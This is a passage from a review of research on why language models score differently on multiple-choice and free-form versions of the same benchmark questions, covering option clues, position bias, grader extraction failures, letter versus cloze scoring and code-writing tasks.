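An average gap hides how often the two formats disagree about the same question. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, wrote 1,080 questions about recordings that last from ten minutes to over two hours, and asked each one in both formats. Language models graded the written answers against a list of criteria and could give partial credit. For five closed models, three from Google's Gemini series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series, Huang and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.8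 as right and a score of at most 0.2 as wrong. About 39% of the answers fell in between. The rest divide as follows, as shares of all answers:

| | Right without options | Wrong without options |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with options** | 21% | 19% |
| **Wrong with options** | 6% | 15% |

The format gap is the difference between the two cells where the formats disagree. Here it is 19 − 6 = 13 points, or 21 points if the partly correct answers are left out of the total. Luck can't explain all of it, because when a model clearly failed to write the answer, it still picked the right option 56% of the time (19 out of 34), compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

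Two features of the design affect the gap in opposite ways. The criteria for written answers include supporting details, most of them with a time in the recording, which widens the gap because a written answer has to contain more than the correct option does. Huang and colleagues also removed questions that a language model could answer from the question and options alone, or with only a transcript added. This narrows the gap, because those questions would have raised the multiple-choice scores.

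For one question, five models had to identify when the first customer testimonial begins in a recording of about ten minutes. Given the options 06:42, 08:12, 08:24 and 09:10, all five correctly picked 08:12. Without the options, they answered 01:14, 04:55, 05:28, 08:31 and 08:44. Two of them quoted the customer's opening words correctly but gave the wrong time. If the models had chosen the option nearest to their own estimate, all five would have been wrong. The options seem to have let them check a few specific moments, which is easier than finding the right one in the whole recording.

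Questions about when something happens showed the steepest drop of any type, with written answers earning only 53% of the multiple-choice score. Counting questions scored low in both formats and barely changed. A list of options doesn't help much if the model can't count the events to check which number is right.

Models can also do better without options. On one summary question, all five models wrote the right answer when they had no options, but none picked it from the list. Four chose a more dramatic wrong option.

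*ClinEdge* (2026) found a more even split in medicine. Seven models judged six patient cases with medical images, both with and without options, and experts graded the results. Of the 42 pairs of judgments, 10 passed only without options and 6 passed only with them, an imbalance that chance could easily produce. One case of wear in the neck vertebrae accounts for 6 of the 10, since all seven models passed it without options and only one passed it with them. Some of the other differences may have little to do with format, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

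## What models take from the answer options

Researchers change one part of a test item at a time to find out how the answer options help a model. They hide the question, hold back the options until the model has finished reasoning, or remove the correct answer from the options.

### Answering without the question

In a choices-only test, the model receives the options but not the question. For the earlier Python item, it would receive four expressions, each of which could be the right answer to some question. If the options contained no clues to the answer, a model could only score at chance.

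Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options and correct answers from one part of each benchmark, then tested it on the rest.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Score without the question | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
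| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

In GoldenSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, and SuperGPQA covers graduate-level subjects. MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, which the model didn't see either.

MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU, but its options reveal more about the correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options. A likely explanation is that a language model gives the distractors it writes a similar length and style, while the correct answer keeps the wording of its original source. A solver can then look for the option that seems to have a different author, without knowing the subject. In the question about cells, each of the nine wrong options lists three things and the correct one lists six. In the nitrogen question, the nine wrong options all have the unit J/K and the correct one is 0 with no unit.

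The trained model scored even higher, 61%, on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written everything, including the correct answers, so the clue there can't be a difference in authorship. Perhaps a model words an answer it takes from a source document differently from one it makes up.

Repairs to a benchmark tend to remove one clue and leave others. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer on the original TruthfulQA. The benchmark's creators then released version 2, which has a single wrong option per question, and the trained model got 83% on that version. GoldenSwag is also a repair, made up of questions from the older HellaSwag test and with fewer known faults. Without seeing the question, untrained models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

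These scores show how much a model trained on the benchmark can infer from the options. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, so training accounts for 18 of the 31 points above chance. A model tested in the normal way doesn't have this preparation unless the benchmark was in its training data.

Stronger models can do well without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions, and told them to use any strategy necessary. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, where chance is about 25%. Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the models could also see the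 question. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer barely helped.

On SuperGPQA, when answering without reasoning, three of the models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) scored about as well without the question as with it. Their scores with the question are therefore weak evidence that they can answer it. When they reasoned first, seeing the question made a clear difference.

### Holding back the options

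A choices-only test can't measure any help that comes from seeing the question and the options together. For example, a model shown only the options 2, 3, 4 and 5 can't tell which is correct, but a model that also sees the equation x³ + x = 30 can try each one. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this kind of help by changing when models see the options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and several sets of maths problems.

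A model that sees the options from the start can try each number in the equation while it reasons. If the options come later, it has to reason from the equation alone, then name a letter as soon as they appear. If there are no options, it also reasons from the equation alone but writes its own value for x, which software compares with the correct one.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with answer options than without them, and the difference was larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77% without options and could gain at most 23 points.

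To allow for lucky guesses, Raman and colleagues use the guessing formula to raise the free-form score, and call the remaining multiple-choice advantage exploitation. If a model scores 95% with four options and 60% without options, guessing would raise the 60% to 70%, so exploitation is 25 points instead of 35. For o3, the same correction lowers the largest possible gain from 23 points to 17. After this correction, nearly every model still scored higher when it could see the options.

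Strict grading probably accounts for some of the rest. The grading program rounds the correct answer to as many decimal places as the model gave, then requires an exact match. If the reference is 2.89 and the model writes 2.887, the program marks the answer wrong, though a person would probably accept it. This may help explain why the gaps are larger than most in the previous section, where language models or people usually did the grading.

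A model that reaches a slightly wrong result can also answer correctly by picking the nearest option. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right with the options in view but wrong without them. For reasoning models, picking the option nearest to their free-form answer explained only about 23% of these successes. The share was much higher for some other models, at 59% for Gemma 3 27B and 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

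Clues in the options alone do not explain most of the gap either. When Raman and colleagues hid the question, the best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. Every reasoning model outscored every non-reasoning model on this test, but results varied greatly between benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80%.

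Scores below chance mostly came from tests that were originally free-form, such as the maths sets. For most of these, Zhang and colleagues had built the wrong options from mistakes made by 60 open models. Wrong options that come from language models therefore don't have to give the answer away, because real mistakes usually have the same form as the correct answer and can mislead a model that can't see the question.

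The delayed condition tests more directly whether models use the options while they reason. To make the comparison fair, Raman and colleagues subtracted each model's choices-only score from its score with the options in view, and the chance level from its delayed score. They also gave credit in the delayed condition when a model wrote the correct answer but then picked the wrong letter. Some models did this often, with Qwen2.5-32B doing it up to two-thirds of the time. Even after these adjustments, all but one of the models compared did better when they could reason with the options in view.

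Most reasoning models can't be used in this comparison because they always reason before answering, so they reason again once the answer options appear. With this second round of reasoning, they scored higher than when they had the options from the start. Qwen3 models are an exception because users can turn their reasoning off. When Raman and colleagues did this for the second step, seeing the options late lowered the Qwen3 models' scores more than those of any non-reasoning model.

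Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores are a good guide to free-form performance if the model reasons only before it sees the options. The ICML conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made. For example, Gemma's choice of 3.2 J/K in the nitrogen question does not reveal the result it had calculated.

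Harder distractors don't reliably solve the problem. Without the question, most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU after correction for chance. But reasoning models still scored higher on MMLU-Pro than the other models did on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues' trained model also did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, unlike most models in the first comparison. The two results are compatible if MMLU-Pro's clues are regularities that a model has to learn from many examples, such as the missing unit in the nitrogen question.

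### Taking the correct answer away

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models often pick the option that seems least wrong, which is enough as long as one of the options is sure to be correct. Replacing an option with "none of the above" removes that guarantee. When "none of the above" is the correct answer, the model has to reject all the other options, which is closer to the verifier's task than to the discriminator's.

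Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, replaced a randomly chosen option with "none of the above" in several popular benchmarks. The replaced option was usually wrong, so most questions kept their original correct answer, yet the average score of 18 open models fell by about 12 points. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75% to 55%, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training in reasoning fell only from 61% to 53%.

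The method fails on questions that ask for the best answer when several are acceptable. If it removes the best answer, the second best becomes correct and "none of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues estimated that about 20% of MMLU questions are of this type and left them unchanged.

The problem matters in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) because medical questions often ask for the best treatment or next step. The researchers replaced the correct option in 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the new versions and confirmed that this option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

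| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. The estimates are rough because there were only 68 questions, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 3 to 19 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medical content is the same, so they take the drops as a sign of pattern matching.

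The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers" leaves the medicine unchanged but makes the task harder. A doctor who is fairly confident that a patient only needs reassurance may start to doubt this when the options include three treatments but not reassurance. The models may also be reluctant to pick "none of the other answers" on any question, as students sometimes are even when it is correct. Bedi and colleagues didn't include questions in which this option replaced a wrong answer, so their results can't separate such reluctance from weak reasoning.

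Raman and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above" in 1 of every k questions, where k is the number of options, and replaced a wrong option in the rest, so a model that always picked "none of the above" would score at the chance level. Reasoning models first solved each question without options and then reasoned again about the altered list. They scored 2 to 15 points lower than on the normal test. DeepSeek-R1 70B picked "none of the above" in 58% of the cases where it was correct and 6% of those where it wasn't, so it used the option selectively but often missed it. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, picked it about equally often in both cases (36% and 37%), so its choice didn't indicate whether the option was correct.

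When Raman and colleagues also hid the question, reasoning models picked "none of the above" 56% of the time, though it was correct only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggests they treated it as a trick question. This partly explains why their average lead over other models fell from 12.6 points to 5.3.

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) removed the correct answer from the options without replacing it. One prompt asks for 0 + 0, gives the options 1 and 4, and tells the model to respond only with A or B. A response passed if it pointed out that neither option was correct or gave the right answer anyway. In a control test with one correct and one wrong option, GPT-4o got every arithmetic question right. With two wrong options, it never objected by default, and it objected less than 1% of the time when the prompt warned that the answer might be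 missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected in 99% of cases with the warning and almost never without it.

GPT-4o can add these numbers, so it chose a wrong option because it was following the prompt. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku even picked an answer when the options to an arithmetic question were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". Models rejected the options much more often when they were allowed to reason step by step. The wording of the instruction also affected the results, with Llama 3.1 405B rejecting the options 80% of the time on average across six versions, compared with 43% for the original wording.

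The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more likely to object that no option is correct. Still, the results are a reason not to treat every wrong choice as a failure of knowledge or reasoning. A model may be able to identify all the options as wrong and pick one anyway because the test requires a choice.

### Shortcuts or sensible inference

Chandak et al. and Raman et al. regard accuracy that depends on the options as a measurement fault, because people who use a model rarely give it a list of possible answers. Balepur et al. also listed shortcuts among the flaws of existing datasets in their earlier paper on multiple-choice evaluation. But in the study of reasoning models, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that choosing the right option without seeing the question isn't always a flaw, because some strategies for doing so use the knowledge and skills the test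 is meant to measure.

A review of 180 reasoning samples shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B answered ARC questions when they saw only the options. Some of the reasoning was as shallow as critics would expect. For example, one model picked 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest". But the models also recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, such as the claim that spiders eat grass, and noticed what several options had in common. They often tried to work out the missing question and then answered it.

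The Python item shows how this could work. Option B adds up the odd numbers in a list, D adds up the even ones, and C counts the odd ones, so the question is probably about odd or even numbers and sums. A model has to understand the code to infer this, and it then has a better than one in four chance of picking B, even though the options don't show whether the question asked for the odd numbers or the even ones.

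When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time if it picked the correct option and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. The figures were similar on MMLU, at 77% and 13%. Shallow cues were more common in failures than in successes on ARC, but not on MMLU.

A model might also reconstruct a question because the question was in its training data. Balepur and colleagues can't rule this out. None of the guesses repeated the original wording exactly, but a model could memorize the gist of a question without its exact words. ARC and MMLU are old, public benchmarks, so memorization is a serious alternative explanation to inference.

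The written reasoning may also not show how the model chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. Models mostly kept the answer they had given without reasoning, and GPT-5 could identify from the reasoning which option a model had picked more than 90% of the time. The researchers also altered the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct one, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. These checks show that the reasoning fits the answers and doesn't hide obvious changes, but not that it caused the choice. A model could pick an option because of its length and then write a plausible justification. Balepur and colleagues themselves treat the reasoning as soft evidence.

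Reading a model's reasoning can at least help find bad questions. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When a gas stove replaced the car engine, the model picked the glass bottle. The new version tests the same chemistry without that clue.

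How much it matters whether a model used sensible inference or a shallow cue depends on the purpose of the score. If a test is meant to measure knowledge, such as the fact that spiders don't eat grass, a model can fairly earn credit by ruling out an option that contradicts that fact. But if the score is meant to predict whether the model can write the answer itself, sensible inference from the options inflates the score just as a shallow cue does, because a free-form question has no options to use.

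Answering correctly without the question also doesn't prove that a model relies on the same clues when it can see the question, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. A model that scores 90% on MMLU with the questions and 39% without them may know the answer to every item in that 39%. Balepur and colleagues checked what the three models wrote when given the same ARC questions in full. The models still recalled facts and eliminated options, but they usually mentioned shallow cues only after solving the problem. When asked about a turtle's speed, for example, one model worked out the answer and then remarked that some of the other speeds were too fast for a turtle.

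## Scoring faults that enlarge, hide or reverse the difference

A model can recognise the right option and still lose the point. Asked which expression sums the odd numbers, it might reply "Answer: C" and then copy out expression B, which is correct. A grader that checks only the letter marks this wrong. Such faults lower the multiple-choice score, so they shrink its lead over the free-form score or make it negative. Marking correct free-form answers wrong increases that lead.

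### Tying an answer to its letter

Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and it picked A, which was pizza. When they swapped pizza and French beans, it picked A again.

To measure this weakness in symbol binding, they gave a model each question with its options in every possible order and recorded how often it chose its most frequent answer. Four options can appear in 24 orders. A model that sticks to one answer gets 100%, even if that answer is wrong, while a model that always picks A gets 25%. On 100 elementary science questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 stayed close to 25%. The code model Codex and the larger version of InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, were far more consistent. GPT-3 scored about half as high as those two.

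Poor binding can hide what a model knows. On the full OpenBookQA test, GPT-3 scored 41% when it picked letters and 57% under the best version of cloze scoring, which doesn't use letters. The larger InstructGPT scored 77% with letters and 58% with cloze scoring.

Errors in naming the option letter can lower a multiple-choice score enough to reverse the gap between formats. Suppose a model recognises the right option on 80% of four-option questions but names a random letter half the time. Its expected score is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 25% = 52.5%. If it can write a correct answer to 60% of the questions, its multiple-choice score would be expected to fall 7.5 points below its written score instead of 20 points above it.

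### Preferring a letter or a place

Position bias has two parts, according to *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023). Models give some letters a higher probability whatever the options are, and they also favour certain places in the list. The preference for letters was the main cause of the bias, while the preference for places varied with the model and the task. The paper's remedy estimates a model's general preference for each letter and removes it from the probabilities, without using any correct answers.

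Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in two older models, BLOOM 7B and Pythia 6.9B. On 1,000 maths questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters, both models picked only B and C.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in newer models by running MMLU four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. The table gives the difference in points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions. None of the models was in a reasoning mode, but in the last two columns they worked step by step before answering.

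| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. This holds for the smallest and largest models, but Qwen3-235B's scores varied more with the position of the correct answer than Qwen3-8B's when the models answered directly. Working step by step reduced the bias more consistently than size did, though GPT-5.2 was an exception. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no position bias in its reasoning mode. The bias was often worse in other languages, and GPT-5.2's difference between positions reached 20.8 points in Chinese even when it worked step by step. CodeMMLU also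 found that scores on programming questions depend on the position of the correct answer.

The 56.9-point difference for Qwen3-1.7B appeared only when the prompt included five solved examples, so the examples can introduce bias. *ABCD* (2026) tests this with questions made of random words, where knowledge doesn't help. Its results show that models respond to the labels, the position of the answer and the distribution of correct answers among the examples.

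Reasoning before answering can also make position bias worse. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters made economic choices with and without explaining their reasoning first. With reasoning, the estimated position bias rose sharply in three of them (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1) and changed direction in Qwen3 8B. These choices measure preferences such as risk aversion, so they may have no correct answer. The results from Li and colleagues, in which reasoning mostly helped, are a better guide for exam questions.

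### Reading the choice out of the text

Molfese and colleagues tested how reliably automatic graders extract a model's choice from its text. Four people read 1,000 responses from eight small models and recorded the option chosen in each response. The researchers then measured how closely the graders agreed with these readings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

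Search patterns fell from 97.9 when the prompt required a fixed form of answer to 84.3 when the models reasoned first. In that second case, the better of two trained extractors also fell, to 90.3, although the human readers still agreed with each other at 97.0. First-token probabilities fell from 94.1 with a fixed form of answer to 74.7 when the models could answer in any form.

Missed answers can change the conclusion of an experiment. On a corrected subset of MMLU, search patterns found no answer in 5.5% of ordinary responses and 8.2% of those with reasoning. Scored this way, reasoning seemed to lower the average score from 57.8% to 57.6%. When a trained extractor was used on the same responses, reasoning raised the score from 59.7% to 60.3%. Requiring a fixed format almost eliminated missed answers, but the models then scored only 58.0%, so a format that makes answers easier to extract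 also impairs reasoning somewhat.

Some responses contain no valid choice. The model may refuse, contradict its own reasoning, attach the wrong letter to an option, or reach the length limit, which was 512 tokens in this study. A longer limit would let the model finish some of the responses that were cut off.

Reading the probabilities directly can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues point out that Llama 3 has one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. The standard MMLU script looks up the first, but the model usually produces the second after a question, so the script compares probabilities that have little to do with the model's choice.

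### Scores below chance

Ignorance alone leaves a model near chance. A score well below chance suggests that something caused right answers to be marked wrong or steered the model away from them. If a grader can't read 40% of a guessing model's responses to four-option questions and marks them wrong, the expected score is 0.6 × 25% = 15%. If B is correct for only a tenth of the questions, a model that always picks B scores 10%.

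Misleading distractors can have the same effect, as in the historical test where models chose modern-sounding answers, so the fault can't be identified from a low score alone. The smallest Flan-T5 model averaged 17% on ten four-option versions of GSM8K, where guessing would average 25%. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because each version had 1,319 questions and guessing would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues don't give a cause. They compared letter probabilities, so the scoring couldn't have failed to extract an answer from text. But the distractors were mistakes that models had made, and they may have seemed more plausible than the right answers. Some code-specialised models have also scored below chance.

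### Correct answers that the grader rejects

Scoring programs can also fail to extract answers from free-form responses, which is why Zhang and colleagues converted GSM8K to multiple choice. The original test asks for the final number after four hash signs, and a program compares that number with the reference. The program could not find a number in many responses, most often because the model repeated itself endlessly, left out the marker, or wrote code instead of solving the problem.

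One problem is to calculate how much Janet earns each day from her ducks' eggs if they lay 16, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat responded with a short Python program that would print the correct answer, 18, but the grader counted the response as invalid. Smaller models and models with chat training produced more invalid answers. Adding the chat formatting that some models were trained with made the problem worse, perhaps because it interrupted the pattern set by the examples.

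The multiple-choice scores correlated strongly with the original scores, whether there were two options or eight. The correlation averaged 0.86 when the wrong options were taken from models' mistakes, compared with 0.71 when they were random numbers close to the correct answer.

Even so, the conversion doesn't isolate the effect of unreadable answers. In the original test, the model writes out its working, but in the new one it has to pick a letter immediately. The best model on the new test, Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored only 61%. A model could easily do worse with options than without them because it couldn't write out its calculations first.

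Zhang and colleagues also report that scores had a standard deviation of only about one point when they reshuffled the options and replaced the distractors. This stability isn't evidence against position bias, because each shuffle spreads the correct answers over all four letters. BLOOM 7B, which picked only B and C in the earlier test, had equally stable scores.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) still consider exact matching too brittle for free-form answers. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, they use a majority vote of three language models, including GPT-5, given the reference answer. The automatic grades, which covered all their question formats, agreed with human graders on about 95% of 200 responses. They don't measure how often exact matching would have failed, so it remains unclear how many points current models lose to such failures.

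### Letter scoring and cloze scoring

Even with perfect reading, a multiple-choice test can produce two very different scores. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families on eight benchmarks, using both letter scoring and cloze scoring, with no examples in the prompt. These are the average scores:

| Benchmark | Letter | Cloze | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
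| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |

If these models could write correct answers to 60% of the ARC-Challenge questions, the format gap would be about +18 points with letter scoring and −18 with cloze scoring.

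Letter scoring suits questions that require comparing the options, such as "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" Cloze scoring suits items that continue a text. A HellaSwag item, for example, might describe a man putting bread in a toaster and ask what he does next. Lee and colleagues suggest that continuing a text resembles what models do in training.

The type of item explains only part of the difference. StoryCloze also asks for the best continuation, yet Robinson and colleagues found that the larger InstructGPT scored 98% on it when answering by letter and at most 82% with cloze scoring. They included five examples in the prompt, which may have shown the model what to do. Lee and colleagues found that examples narrowed the difference between the two methods, but the weaker method often still scored lower even with ten examples.

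They also tried to choose the better method for each item. Rules based on grammar, such as using cloze scoring whenever an option completes the sentence, made results worse. On OpenBookQA, the average score was 17 points lower than with letter scoring throughout. A classifier trained on the models' own successes raised average scores by 6 to 7 points on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA.

Those gains may not reflect hidden ability, because the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer. The classifier could learn to choose letter scoring whenever the correct answer is in the position the model tends to pick. Qwen3 0.6B rose from 53% to 81% on WinoGrande, which has two options per item. A model that always picked A under letter scoring could make a similar jump if the classifier used letter scoring for every item with the answer at A and cloze scoring for the rest.

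### How much of the gap is format skill

A model might know an answer but lack practice in giving it in a certain format. If so, training in that format should narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues tested this by rewriting 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three wordings of each. A model passed if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. They trained GLM4-9B, an open model, on some of the questions and tested it on others.

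| Training | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 21.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 26.6 |
| 30% of questions in all four formats | 51.6% | 30.7% | 20.9 |
| All questions in all four formats | 52.6% | 34.2% | 18.4 |

The two middle rows show training runs that used the same amount of data. Training only on multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points and left the open-ended score unchanged, so the gap widened because the model improved at one format. Training on a mix of formats gave an open-ended score about 4 points higher than training on multiple choice alone.

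Format skill therefore accounts for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Full training in all four formats, with about twice as much data as the middle rows, raised the open-ended score by 7.6 points, roughly a third of the original gap. The multiple-choice score also rose, so the gap shrank by less than 3 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, the same training raised the open-ended score by only about 1 point. Longer training might do more, since the model went through the data only once.

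Liu and colleagues also report that the untrained GLM4-9B passed 77% of questions in at least one format but only 12% in all four. A larger version with 32 billion parameters passed 26% in all four. These figures make models look more inconsistent than they are, because true/false questions are easy to guess. With four options, a model that guessed every time would pass about 58% of questions in at least one format. Human reviewers also judged that about 8% of the rewrites didn't preserve the original answer.

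### Checking a format gap

Before interpreting a gap between the two formats, an evaluator should check both for answers that the grader couldn't parse. Reading a sample of these answers by hand shows whether they contain a clear choice or a correct result in the wrong form. Genuine refusals and contradictions can still be marked wrong, but the evaluator should count them separately.

The next check is the order of the options. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, argues that a single reshuffle mixes position bias with random variation and differences between questions, and instead tests every order of each question's options. That takes 24 runs per question with four options but over 3.6 million with ten. Rotating the list is a compromise that puts each option in each position once and takes only as many runs as there are options. The score for each position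 matters too, because the average can hide a strong preference for one letter.

Comparing the score with chance is useful only after that. Suppose a model scores 52% on four-option questions and 55% on the same questions without options, a gap of −3 points. The grader failed to read 24% of the multiple-choice responses, and three-quarters of those gave the right option. Counting them as correct raises the score to 70%, and averaging over the option orders raises it to 73%. Correcting for chance lowers it to 64%, which is 9 points above the free-form score. The grader's failures were the main reason the model had seemed slightly worse at picking answers than at writing them.

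## Programming tasks tested in both formats

Studies of programming disagree about whether answer options help models. Models score much higher when they pick a number from a list than when they write a program to calculate it. But several models score lower when they choose among programs than when they write their own. The second result is unexpected because, according to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), studies usually find that checking a solution is easier than producing one.

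### Calculating a number with code

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced AtmosCoder-Bench in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. It has 436 atmospheric-science problems that models answer by writing a program. To compare formats, they used 670 items from an older test, AtmosSci-Bench, which has 67 problems with ten sets of numbers each.

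In option mode, the model received the problem with four options and answered with a letter. In code mode, it received only the problem and had to write a Python function called `solve()`. The researchers ran the function and accepted any result within 5% of the reference value. If the code didn't run, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five attempts in total, but it couldn't retry if the code ran and returned a wrong number.

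The answer options are numbers, so the comparison tests whether models are better at choosing a calculated result than at producing one. It doesn't test whether they recognise correct code.

| Model | With options | Code, within 5% | Code, within 10% | Code, within 20% | With options, corrected for chance | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 61.9% | 92.7% | 30.8 |
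| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 53.0% | 54.6% | 55.7% | 84.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 84.1% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 53.0% | 73.5% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 27.2% | 28.1% | 29.6% | 51.1% | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.0% | 19.3% | 20.0% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 20.8 |

Ran and colleagues took the option scores of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B from the AtmosSci-Bench paper and produced the other results themselves. Before any correction, the gaps are 30 to 45 points. The last column corrects the option score for chance and uses the most generous grading of the code. Accepting results within 20% instead of 5% adds only 2 to 3 points, so few of the wrong numbers were close to correct.

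Some of the remaining gap comes from bad questions. An audit had two models solve the 67 problems independently and flagged 19 of them. In nine, both models' answers differed from the answer key, and in the other ten, the two models' answers differed from each other. Without the flagged problems, the gap falls to 12 points for GPT-5.5, 16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 27 for DeepSeek-V4-flash, the only three models with multiple-choice scores for the reduced set.

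The flagged problems show how much a list of options can help. The published scores imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the answer in the key on about 89% of them, but that its own program came within 20% of that answer on only about 17%. The options may have shown which reading of an ambiguous problem the key was based on. When the key was wrong, the model could still match it by picking the number closest to its own result.

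A model can also get credit for a real mistake by picking the closest option. Suppose the right answer is 12, the other options are 3, 40 and 95, and a model calculates 17. In code mode that is wrong even with a 20% tolerance, but in option mode the model picks 12 and gets full credit. Ran and colleagues found that when a model's program was far off, the model often reached the same wrong value in option mode and then chose the nearest option, sometimes remarking that its value wasn't on the list. Problems with several parts add to the effect, because one letter can get credit for the whole problem while the program has to get every quantity right.

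Ran and colleagues tested whether models lose points in code mode simply because they have to write a working program. They also let models answer the same 436 problems in prose, without options. For models that can code, the code and prose scores differed by no more than about 3 points. GPT-5.5 with reasoning, for instance, scored 97.6% with code and 95.6% in prose. For the weakest models in the table, the programming may still account for some of the lost points.

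### Choosing a finished function

CodeMMLU comes closer to testing whether models recognise correct code. Manh and colleagues turned HumanEval's problems into four-option questions in which every option is a program. The correct option is HumanEval's solution, and language models wrote the three distractors. The researchers ran all the options and kept a distractor only if it was executable and passed fewer than half of the problem's tests.

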